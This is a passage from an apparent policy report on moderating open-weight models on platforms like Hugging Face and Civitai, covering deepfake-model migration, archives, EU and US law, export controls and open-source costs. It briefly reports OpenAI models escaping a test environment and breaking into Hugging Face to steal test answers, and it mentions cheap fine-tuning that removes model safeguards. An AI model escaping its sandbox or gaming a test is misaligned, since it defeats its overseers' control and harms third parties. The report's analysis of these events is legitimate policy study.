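10a Labs says Triangle104's copies persist elsewhere but doesn't count them. At least some of the models must have survived, because several repackagers often work on the same one. For example, mradermacher and Triangle104 had both compressed a version of Dolphin made for Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models. Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would look for another copy of each lost model and check whether its downloads rose after the account disappeared.

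Honest users lost files too, because Triangle104 also offered compressed versions of ordinary models, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and a Qwen model for mathematics. 10a Labs estimates that 74% of the account's output was safety-stripped, so about 330 ordinary repositories would have gone as well. That estimate may be unreliable, because the same calculation gives 6% for the student's account, when 364 of its more than 26,000 models would be only 1.4%.

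### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The evidence is better for image models, because Civitai removed tens of thousands of them after a single rule change in May 2025. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured the supply before the change, using data on every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity", which nearly always meant that the model made realistic images of a particular person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reported a similar figure, with 33,804 of the 221,304 Civitai models surveyed flagged as imitating a real person.

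Most of these models were adapters. Some creators trained theirs on as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. Of about 2,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Civitai's rules already prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders mostly hinted at that use in tags and descriptions. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 uploaders. One person uploaded 975 of them, but about half of the uploaders had only one each, so banning the most active accounts would have left many of the models available.

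Payment companies pushed Civitai to tighten its content rules. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes how the site banned some kinds of sexual content, stopped people from earning money with content based on real people, and made that content harder to find. Then in May, Civitai banned all content based on real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the site also cited new laws, and said it had to finish the removal that week to continue talks with payment partners.

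Users had begun saving models earlier that month, when they saw the rules tightening. Hundreds of people joined a group on Discord, a chat service, and some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so roughly 10% were known to have moved. The real share could be higher, because the reporter found the copies through the group's index and would have missed any not listed there.

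That 10% is a share of models, and the share of users who moved could be very different. If the group saved the most popular models first, those 5,000 could account for most of the earlier downloads.

The copies were at least harder to find. Uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name wouldn't bring them up. People had to know about a separate website that matched the old Civitai pages to the new addresses. This would probably put off casual searchers but not members of the Discord group.

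Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies with little effort. Civitai identified each model by its SHA-256 hash, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models' hashes. Comparing new uploads with that list would have caught unchanged files even if they had been renamed. To catch altered files, or to carry a model's gate over to its copies, the platform would also need to compare the weights.

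### Archives and rival platforms

Platforms also copy models from each other. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 models on eight image-model platforms that uploaders advertised for uses the platforms' rules restrict. The platforms themselves had mirrored 40.76% of these, meaning they had republished a model, or at least its page, from another site. On SeaArt, 749 of 806 came from Civitai. Most of the 23,947 were for sexual images or copyrighted characters, and only 935 imitated real people, so the results may not fully apply to sexual deepfakes.

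Copying annoys some people who make these models. Four developers pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into their models' descriptions, partly to trace stolen copies by searching for the text. The phrases might also get a copy removed from a platform with strict political censorship.

One archive site collects models from many platforms and publishes no content rules. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai first tightened its policy, a large batch of Civitai models appeared there. Wang and colleagues call this a mass migration, but the archive's operators could have imported the models in bulk themselves. In May, Civitai gained 446 new models of the kinds studied, almost as many as the 451 it gained in April. Civitai had already removed 997 of the archive's 8,318 models in the study.

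The archive relies heavily on Hugging Face for storage. It linked to 3,820 model files there, in 942 repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had an empty model card or none, so a visitor would have little reason to report them. Hugging Face could still check them all in about 157 hours, or a month's work for one person, if each repository took ten minutes.

Some accounts openly re-upload deleted models. Machine Learning Backup, which has 25 models on Hugging Face, describes them as "Deleted content that was scraped and backed up". It also says that some came from creators who wanted to retire. Platforms therefore shouldn't treat every re-upload as evasion.

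*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows that people who make sexual deepfakes use such archives. For 41 days in early 2026, the researchers followed a 4chan board where users request fake nudes, and found working links to 1,451 sexual models. One archive, which they don't name, supplied 98.7% of them. The original platforms had deleted 63.0% of the archive's models at least once. The researchers counted only links that still worked, so this figure is not the share of deleted models that survive.

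Even removing every model of a particular person would miss much of the abuse on that board. Newer tools can undress or animate someone from a single photograph, without a model trained on that person. Of the 24,105 fake images and videos in the study, 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities. Presumably few of them had been the subject of a model on Civitai.

Hosted services offer another route. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 of the models in their study on Runware, a company that runs models on its own servers for paying developers. Its customers don't need to download anything, so removing or gating a model on the original platform doesn't affect them.

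### Peer-to-peer copies

BitTorrent lets users share files directly between their computers, so no hosting platform has to store them. Each user downloads pieces of a file from several others and can then pass them on. The file stays available as long as the connected users have all its pieces between them.

LibreAGI is a members-only BitTorrent site for preserving open-weight models. 박 (2026), in the Korean article *LibreAGI*, reports that the site listed 33 models on 30 November 2026, totalling about 936 gigabytes, including 23 with their refusals removed. Members earn credit for sharing files, at four times the basic rate if they have the only copy. Newcomers need an invitation or have to apply, which keeps out most casual users.

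Shutting down the site might not remove the models, because its public catalogue includes the information another site would need to reconnect people who still have the files. The catalogue also gives hashes, which make it easier to trust a copy from a stranger.

So far LibreAGI is a backup for Hugging Face. 박 checked on 1 December and found that all 30 source repositories were still on Hugging Face with no gates, so anyone could download the models there without joining. LibreAGI has 23 safety-stripped models, while Hugging Face has thousands. LibreAGI would matter more if Hugging Face began removing such models in large numbers.

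### A simple model of displacement

Displacement happens when people blocked in one place get the same thing somewhere else. If a control blocks a share *b* of ill-intentioned attempts, and a share *s* of the blocked attempts succeed elsewhere, misuse falls by *b*(1 − *s*).

Suppose 1,000 people try to get a model for making fake nudes and a control blocks 60% of them. The same control affects 100,000 honest users, and 5% of them give up. These numbers and the two values of *s* below are invented for illustration.

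| | *s* = 0.70 | *s* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts blocked | 600 | 600 |
| Blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere | 420 | 570 |
| Attempts prevented | 180 | 30 |
| Honest users who give up | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest users lost per attempt prevented | about 28 | about 167 |

When nearly everyone can find another source, better blocking achieves little. With *s* at 0.95, raising *b* from 0.6 to 0.9 would prevent only 15 more attempts, while reducing *s* to 0.70 and leaving *b* at 0.6 would prevent 150 more.

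No one has measured any of these inputs for a real control on a model platform. The Civitai case comes closest. There, 10% of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face, but *s* depends on how many people found a substitute. Researchers could get closer to a value for *s* by comparing downloads of the banned models before May 2025 with downloads of their copies afterwards. They would need download counts for individual files, because many copies are in shared repositories, including two that each hold the same 9,982 files.

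The value of *s* must also vary between people. Suppose 80% of those blocked are casual users, of whom 20% find another source, and the other 20% are committed users, of whom 95% do. The overall *s* would then be 0.35, and the control would prevent 390 of the 1,000 attempts. But on the 4chan board, people who can't make fake nudes themselves ask others to do it, and one person there had posted 780 images and videos. A casual user who can't download a model may ask someone like that instead, so the formula would overstate the benefit if it counted only downloads.

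The number of honest users who give up depends heavily on how narrow the control is. If it covered only models of real people, it might affect 1,000 honest users instead of 100,000. Fifty of them would give up, or fewer than two for each attempt prevented, even with *s* at 0.95. The ratio also gives equal weight to one lost user and one prevented attempt, although the user may just pick a different model and the attempt may have been to make a sexual image of a child.

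Platforms could lower *s* by working together. Wang and colleagues propose that platforms share hashes of models that break their rules and tell each other when they remove one. But one platform's mistake could then spread to the rest. If Hugging Face had shared its removal of the Xi Jinping singing model, for example, other platforms might have deleted it too. Platforms should therefore limit sharing to a few serious categories, such as nonconsensual intimate imagery, and review each match before removing anything. An archive with no content rules would probably ignore the shared hashes, but it would lose many of its files if Hugging Face acted on them.

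## What the law requires and permits

No law prohibits Hugging Face from comparing uploads with a list of banned models. It is less clear whether any law requires it to do so. The answer differs between Europe and the United States and depends on whether the platform only stores a model or also runs it.

### Liability for what users upload

In the EU, the Digital Services Act has covered hosting platforms of every size since February 2024. Article 6 protects a host from liability for material that users store, as long as the host doesn't know the material is illegal. Once it finds out, it has to quickly remove the material or block access to it. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor uploads, so EU governments can't order Hugging Face to search its whole catalogue for deepfake tools.

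Most hosts learn about illegal material from notices. Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every host to provide an electronic way to send them. A notice should give the exact address of the material, the reason it is illegal, and usually the sender's name and email address. The host is treated as knowing about the illegal material if a careful host could recognise the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal examination. A woman's report of a fake nude of herself should easily meet that test, but a report of a safety-stripped language model probably won't, because EU law doesn't ban such models as a class.

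A model trained on the woman's photographs falls in between. The file isn't a sexual image, so a host could argue that it contains nothing illegal. But the Act's definition of illegal content includes information that breaks the law through its connection with an activity, such as selling a banned product. Now that the EU prohibits supplying some deepfake tools, a notice about such a tool carries more weight than it did a month ago.

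American law protects platforms more. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a court can't treat a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, even if the platform ignored a complaint. The woman generally couldn't sue Hugging Face over a model that another user made and uploaded.

Section 230 doesn't block federal prosecutions or intellectual-property claims, which is one reason platforms act on copyright notices. It also doesn't protect material that the platform helped create. The weights in a repository come entirely from the uploader, but when a Space produces a fake nude, Hugging Face's servers compute the image. A victim could argue that the platform helped make it. Hugging Face would answer that the developer chose the model and the visitor wrote the prompt. How Section 230 applies to AI output is unsettled, so running a model is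 legally riskier than storing one.

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms that mainly carry user-generated content to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The duty covers AI-generated images but not the models that make them. If it applies to Hugging Face, the person shown in a sample image on a model's page could use the Act to have the image removed, but not the model.

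### The EU ban on nudification apps

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. This ban took effect on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

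A developer breaks the ban by releasing a system intended for making such material. A developer also breaks it by releasing a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and that foreseeably and repeatedly makes the material without significant technical modification. The regulation's introductory notes list possible safeguards, including refusal training, output filters and ways to report abuse. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

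| What a developer releases | Whether the ban covers it |
|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing people | Yes, because of its purpose |
| A photo editor that undresses people on request and has no filter | Probably, because the result is foreseeable and nothing prevents it |
| A photo editor with a good filter that someone manages to trick | Probably not, if the developer responds properly to reported failures |
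| An image model's weights, with no interface | Unclear, because the ban covers AI systems |

Many of the Spaces that AI Forensics examined would belong in the second row, because a plain request involves no technical modification at all.

The last row matters most for downloads. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A Space clearly has an interface, but a bare file of weights doesn't. A court might still decide that a repository with weights, a loading script and instructions amounts to a system. It might also have to decide whether fine-tuning a general model on photographs of one person, which hobbyists can now do easily, counts as a significant modification.

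The AI Act generally exempts open-source systems, but the exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published while the text was under negotiation, argued that open-source developers who take suitable precautions shouldn't be liable when others misuse their systems. The final text partly reflects this position. It requires only reasonable safeguards, and regulators must consider how a developer released a system, including as open source, when they judge the developer's response to misuse. This is fair, because a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

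Hobbyists may also escape the ban, because the AI Act defines putting a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supply is free. Someone who uploads a model of an actress for fun may not meet that definition. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home falls under criminal law instead. The ban is therefore much better suited to stopping companies that run undressing apps than the uploaders who moved Civitai's deleted models to Hugging Face.

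### Whether the ban binds the host

The ban applies to providers, who develop a system and release it under their own name, and to deployers, who use one. The provider of a Space is normally the developer who built it. Hugging Face would be the provider of an image editor it released under its own brand, but it probably doesn't become the provider of somebody else's editor by supplying the page and the server.

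The AI Act also leaves the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts in place, so the ban probably applies to Hugging Face indirectly. Once a valid notice shows that a Space breaks the ban, the platform has to act quickly or risk liability. A regulator could argue that the protection doesn't apply here, because it covers only storage and Hugging Face also runs the model. No court has ruled on this, and the ban is only days old.

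A company that breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act in August, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission itself supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

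EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, criticises legislators for rushing the ban through by the wrong procedure. It also objects that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits. A European developer could therefore keep selling an undressing app to customers outside the EU.

The ban could make testing easier. Its notes say it shouldn't prevent people from testing whether a system makes child sexual abuse material, if national law gives them a defence. In countries with such a defence, a platform or its contractor could test hosted apps this way without breaking the AI Act. Elsewhere testers would still risk prosecution, so national governments need to make the defence clear.

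### Open repositories in other EU and UK laws

The rest of the AI Act places few duties on hosting platforms. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the companies that develop them, wherever those companies are based. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". They lose this exemption if they make money from the model, but according to the Act's recitals, putting a component in an open repository doesn't by itself count as making money from it.

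Makers of safety-stripped models mostly fall outside these duties too. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

The AI Act requires companies that supply parts for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing to help the system's maker comply. It exempts people who publish tools and components under an open-source licence, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

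The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, is clearer about hosts. According to its notes, hosting software in an open repository, including a package manager, doesn't in itself put that software on the market. A host counts as a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of its own commercial activity. Hugging Face is therefore more likely to have duties for programs it develops, such as the Transformers library, than for its users' models. Most of the Act's requirements apply from December 2027. They concern security flaws, so they would help with malicious files but do little about misused models.

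The UK has relied more on criminal law. In December 2025 its government said it planned to add an offence of creating or supplying nudification tools to its Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. An offence of supply could apply to a hobbyist who gives a model away, whom the EU ban may not cover. In England and Wales, it has also been a crime since February 2026 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, whatever the tool.

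### Export controls before and after publication

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses, generally exclude anything freely available to the public. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a control on the weights of very large models that, as Gomes explains, also exempted "published" weights. These were weights that the developer had made available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek's models all qualified for the exemption. In May 2025 the department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

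Gating a model could weaken the argument that it is published. A click-through that approves everyone probably changes little, but the weights are hardly available to the public if the owner approves each laboratory by hand and forbids it to share them. A developer who follows the safest practice for a dangerous biology model might therefore take on export duties that they would avoid by releasing the weights openly.

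In June 2026 the department tried to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had never published. It sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use them. It acted because of a possible way to bypass the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one.

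Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

The government's legal position was uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter used a power to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, but it is unsettled whether answering a prompt from abroad counts as an export. Another Lawfare article calls this "far from clear". The government has a better argument about particular answers, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. Just Security, a law and policy site, gives the example of a user abroad who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system.

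This argument could affect Hugging Face as well as Anthropic. Even if a model's weights are published, a Space running that model might give a foreign visitor controlled information. Hugging Face doesn't know its visitors' nationalities either.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after the Commerce Department's letter, and the department had no way to switch it off. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

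The most promising time to control weights is before publication, while a company still holds the only copies. Governments can also restrict advanced chips and access to hosted models. Hosting platforms are poorly suited to enforcing export controls. To keep a published model away from foreigners, Hugging Face would have to verify the nationality of everyone who downloaded it, and a single American could then post a copy elsewhere. According to a separate Just Security article, export controls on open models are likely to be porous and to disrupt innovation.

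American officials have still considered acting against Chinese developers. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, of using deceptive queries to copy an American model's abilities. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that such copying could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to the foreign businesses on it. Listing wouldn't by itself stop people from downloading Moonshot's published models. Sanctions could be harder for a platform to deal with, because they might stop it from providing Moonshot with an account.

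The US government's AI risk review currently covers closed models but not open ones, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The article argues that the campaign "overshot its mark". That criticism is reasonable, because testing a model before release matters more when the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would also give the company a direct interest in how the government treats hosting platforms.

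### A licence to publish weights and the First Amendment

Congress could require developers of powerful models to get a licence before publishing the weights. Such a law would face a First Amendment challenge, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they speak.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The classic example comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to ban a film, and prove there that the ban was justified. A licensing agency for AI models could follow the same steps.

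The main objection is that weights aren't speech, which would make these protections unnecessary. An article in Lawfare points out that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, which is why courts in the 1990s protected some of it. Weights are only instructions for a machine, and people can't read them as they read code.

Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that large language models are "pure speech" because they are built from human expression. Under that view, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. A fair procedure alone would not be enough to uphold a licensing law that covered many harmless models.

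A third Lawfare article takes the middle position that AI systems are tools for expression and deserve weaker protection than speech itself. This is the most convincing of the three, because a model can design a protein as well as write a political essay. A law that forbade models to criticise the government would restrict speech, while a law against releasing a model that can design a pathogen would mainly target what the model can do.

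In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), a computer science professor and an inventor challenged the federal ban on distributing tools that break copy protection. The appeals court refused to strike down the ban as a whole, which is somewhat encouraging for the government. But the challengers had dropped their claims about how the ban applied to their own work, so a developer refused a licence could still bring a narrower challenge.

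Vagle's advice is sensible because, if weights are speech, a court could strike down a law that lacks these protections. If weights turn out not to be speech, the protections will only have added some delay and paperwork for the government. The deadline is a problem, though, because an agency that runs out of time to test a dangerous model can't recall the weights once they are released, whereas a censor who wrongly allows a film can try to stop later screenings. Congress would have to let a court extend the pause while testing continued, and the longer the pause lasted, the more it would look like the censorship that *Freedman* was meant to prevent.

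### What a platform can do voluntarily

American law gives Hugging Face wide freedom to remove or restrict models. The First Amendment restricts only the government, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to carry can be protected expression. Section 230 also protects platforms that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable, even if it is lawful. Yannic Kilcher would therefore have had little chance of forcing Hugging Face to restore GPT-4chan.

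Officials have less freedom to make platforms do this. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Senator Hassan could lawfully ask Hugging Face why it didn't filter its image tools, but a regulator who threatened to punish the company unless it removed lawful models would have a much weaker legal position.

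The EU lets platforms set their own rules too, but regulates how they apply them. A host must explain its restrictions in its terms, apply them with regard for users' rights, and give uploaders reasons when it removes something. If Hugging Face took down the Xi Jinping singing model today, it would have to tell the uploader which law or rule it was relying on. It might still cite the software licence's ban on political use, but the uploader would have a clear decision to contest.

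Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it looks for illegal material in good faith. But what it finds can still count against it. If an automated test shows that a Space undresses people on request and Hugging Face leaves it online, the company can no longer say it didn't know. A platform should therefore start with a category small enough for its staff to deal with every result, such as image-editing Spaces, before it scans millions of files.

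## What restrictions cost open-source development

Signing rules take up developers' time, licence checks sometimes wrongly flag them for violations, and download gates keep some of them from getting models. Restrictions can do broader damage if they leave people with fewer capable models to run on their own machines, as Hugging Face's security team needed to do in July 2026.

### The July 2026 break-in

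The intruder got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. It then collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered any public model, dataset or Space.

Hugging Face's security team wanted to use language models to analyse the log of an AI intruder's actions, which held more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

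Five days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, OpenAI said its own models were responsible (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards to test the models' hacking ability. The models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Restricting open weights wouldn't have prevented this attack, but it could have slowed the response.

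Willison considers the case the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. It is also good evidence that defenders need a capable model that no provider can block in an emergency. If GLM-5.2 had required a two-day wait for approval, it would have been little use to a team that hadn't already downloaded it.

The case is much weaker evidence for hosting safety-stripped models. The team used Z.ai's own release, so defenders could still do the same analysis if Hugging Face banned every safety-stripped model. An ordinary open model might refuse other defensive work, such as writing an exploit to test a fix, but the team didn't report needing that.

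Commercial providers could solve part of the problem by vetting security teams and relaxing the safeguards for them, but the teams would still have to send stolen credentials and other sensitive data to an outside company.

Small organisations may not be able to copy Hugging Face's solution. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Even at four bits each, they take up about 377 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a Qwen model with 27 billion weights would be enough. That model would fit on a good gaming computer, but the case doesn't show whether it could have analysed the attack.

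### Research and auditing

Open weights let researchers repeat each other's experiments. If a paper gives a model's name and hash, another laboratory can run the same file years later. A company can change or retire a hosted model at any time. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026, anyone halfway through an experiment on them had to stop.

Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data, so researchers can repeat tests on a finished model but not the training that produced it.

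Auditors can also examine an open-weight model without asking its developer, as AI Forensics did in its audit of Spaces. If the developers had controlled access to the code and models, they could have refused the auditors. People can test a hosted model through an ordinary account, but they can't study the calculations inside the model, and the provider can close the account.

Andrew Arditi and his colleagues needed that kind of access to discover how refusals work. Their discovery also helped other people build tools that remove refusals.

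A ban on publishing models with their safeguards removed would especially affect safety researchers. They could still make such models privately, as the Apertus developers did for their outside evaluators, but they couldn't easily let strangers check their results. A platform could avoid most of this loss by letting researchers share the models with people whose access requests are manually approved.

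### Private use, small firms and smaller languages

People who run a model on their own computer don't have to send their data to anyone. A therapist, for example, could use one to summarise session notes that confidentiality rules forbid sharing with an AI company. This use depends on small, repackaged copies, because few therapists have the hardware to run the full-size originals.

More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Huang. That figure shows wide demand, but it doesn't measure how much a restriction would harm them. It could include both businesses that rely on the platform every day and businesses where a single engineer downloaded a model to try it.

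Small firms can also rent access to hosted models, which has become much cheaper. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures that Gomes cites. Price is therefore a weaker reason to need open weights than it was. Control is a better reason, because a firm with its own copy doesn't have to rebuild its product when a provider withdraws a model.

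For smaller languages, the main benefit of open models is that local people can adapt them. A large AI company has little commercial reason to improve its model for a language with 300,000 speakers, but a university in the region could fine-tune an open one. There is little direct evidence of this benefit, but researchers could test it by comparing the best hosted model with the best locally tuned one across several such languages. The hosted model might perform better in some of them.

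### The argument of *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the most developed case that restricting open weights can backfire. The argument starts with the claim that most countries can't train advanced models. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions (groups of data centres that customers can rent), and only 30 have regions with GPUs. The United States and China together have 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world has 52. The United States also has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters. This is strong evidence that training is concentrated, although a company in a country without GPUs can rent them abroad.

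Gomes infers that open weights are one of the main ways for poorer countries to get AI they control, because someone else has already paid for the training. This is convincing for models small enough to run on local machines, but a country without GPUs would still have to run a model as large as GLM-5.2 in somebody else's data centre.

Gomes expects restrictions on open weights to push use elsewhere if governments don't offer a supervised alternative. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

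Neither example involves open weights, and in one respect the survey supports the opposite conclusion. Many public AI tools run on their provider's servers, so the provider can know what employees type into them even if the employer doesn't.

Gomes also argues that restricting open weights doesn't address the real weakness, because people can remove the safeguards from closed models too. In one experiment, researchers removed those of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten training examples and at a cost of less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning also broke the safeguards of Llama 2, an open-weight model.

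Closed services can still monitor their customers and revoke access. OpenAI can inspect the training examples, test the tuned model, delete it and close the customer's account, but nobody can delete every copy of a tuned Llama. The experiment shows that the safeguards on both kinds of model were fragile, but the damage is much easier to contain on a closed service. Gomes partly accepts this, conceding that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where auditors can see it.

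Monitoring can expose confidential work to the provider, and its automated checks block defenders as well as attackers. Revocation can also go too far, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Gomes would rather build controls into AI chips. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs, and the most capable models would run only on approved hardware. The chips would also lose some functions unless they periodically checked in with an authority. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would remain outside these controls for years and that governments could abuse the controls.

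This plan would do little about most of the misuse on Hugging Face. The records would cover only training runs above a certain size, so they would leave out removing a model's refusals or tuning an image model on one person's photographs. Gomes criticises the EU's AI Act for relying on size thresholds that miss such changes, but the proposed records would miss them too.

The paper makes a good case against broad limits on open weights, especially in countries with no affordable alternative. Its case is much weaker against a narrow measure, such as requiring approval to download a model that can write working exploits and has had its safeguards removed. Gomes agrees that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities.

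### Nvidia's interests as an owner

When a few platforms decide what people can publish, their owners' interests matter. Microsoft already owns GitHub, and Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia has held a minority stake since 2023 (Hajdari, 2026, *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, proposed the deal because he thought open-source AI needed more money and a larger audience.

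Nvidia makes most of the chips that run AI, so it gains when more people run models themselves. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* suggests that buying Hugging Face could also help Nvidia if large customers such as Meta and Microsoft buy fewer chips. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that in July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter from 25 companies supporting open weights.

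Huang also opposes shutting Chinese models out of the United States. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies lobbying to shut them out. Both sell access to closed models, so they also have a commercial interest in the question.

Given these interests, Nvidia seems more likely to remove too few models than too many, so favouritism is the bigger concern for developers. Huang has promised that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware. His announcement doesn't mention search rankings, moderation or removals. Nvidia is the platform's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. It could keep these promises and still rank its own models above a rival's, or apply the content rules more strictly to the rival.

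Delangue argues that companies with closed models hold most of the power and that the deal will spread it. In Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, an Nvidia vice-president says Nvidia has a reason to stay neutral, since Hugging Face can grow only if developers trust it. That incentive is real while developers can easily leave, but it would weaken if Hugging Face reached Delangue's goal of 100 million users, because developers who left would lose most of their audience.

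Nvidia's record gives some reason for doubt. Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute* describes a report that Nvidia abandoned a promise to open-source the core of LeptonAI, a startup it bought in April 2025.

The promise to keep Hugging Face open also depends on who runs Nvidia. *Nvidia : Hugging Face défend l’IA open source* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that Huang's departure from his post on 12 November raised doubts about the company's support for open models. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump urged it to, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Peck, 2026). If the administration ever wanted Hugging Face to remove lawful models, that intervention could make it harder for Nvidia to refuse.

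The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to an October Reuters report cited in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The department hasn't announced any attempt to block the purchase. France has a separate antitrust investigation into Nvidia, but no EU or UK merger review of this deal appears to be public. The companies still aim to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

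Regulators should ask for more than a general promise of openness. They could make Hugging Face publish how it ranks models and let developers appeal against removals to someone outside Nvidia.

### Who pays for reviewers and appeals

Platforms normally pay their own reviewers, and the cost depends heavily on how often their automated checks are wrong. On Hugging Face, a hypothetical detector for models stripped of their safeguards would need a little over two full-time reviewers and wrongly flag about 30 uploads a day.

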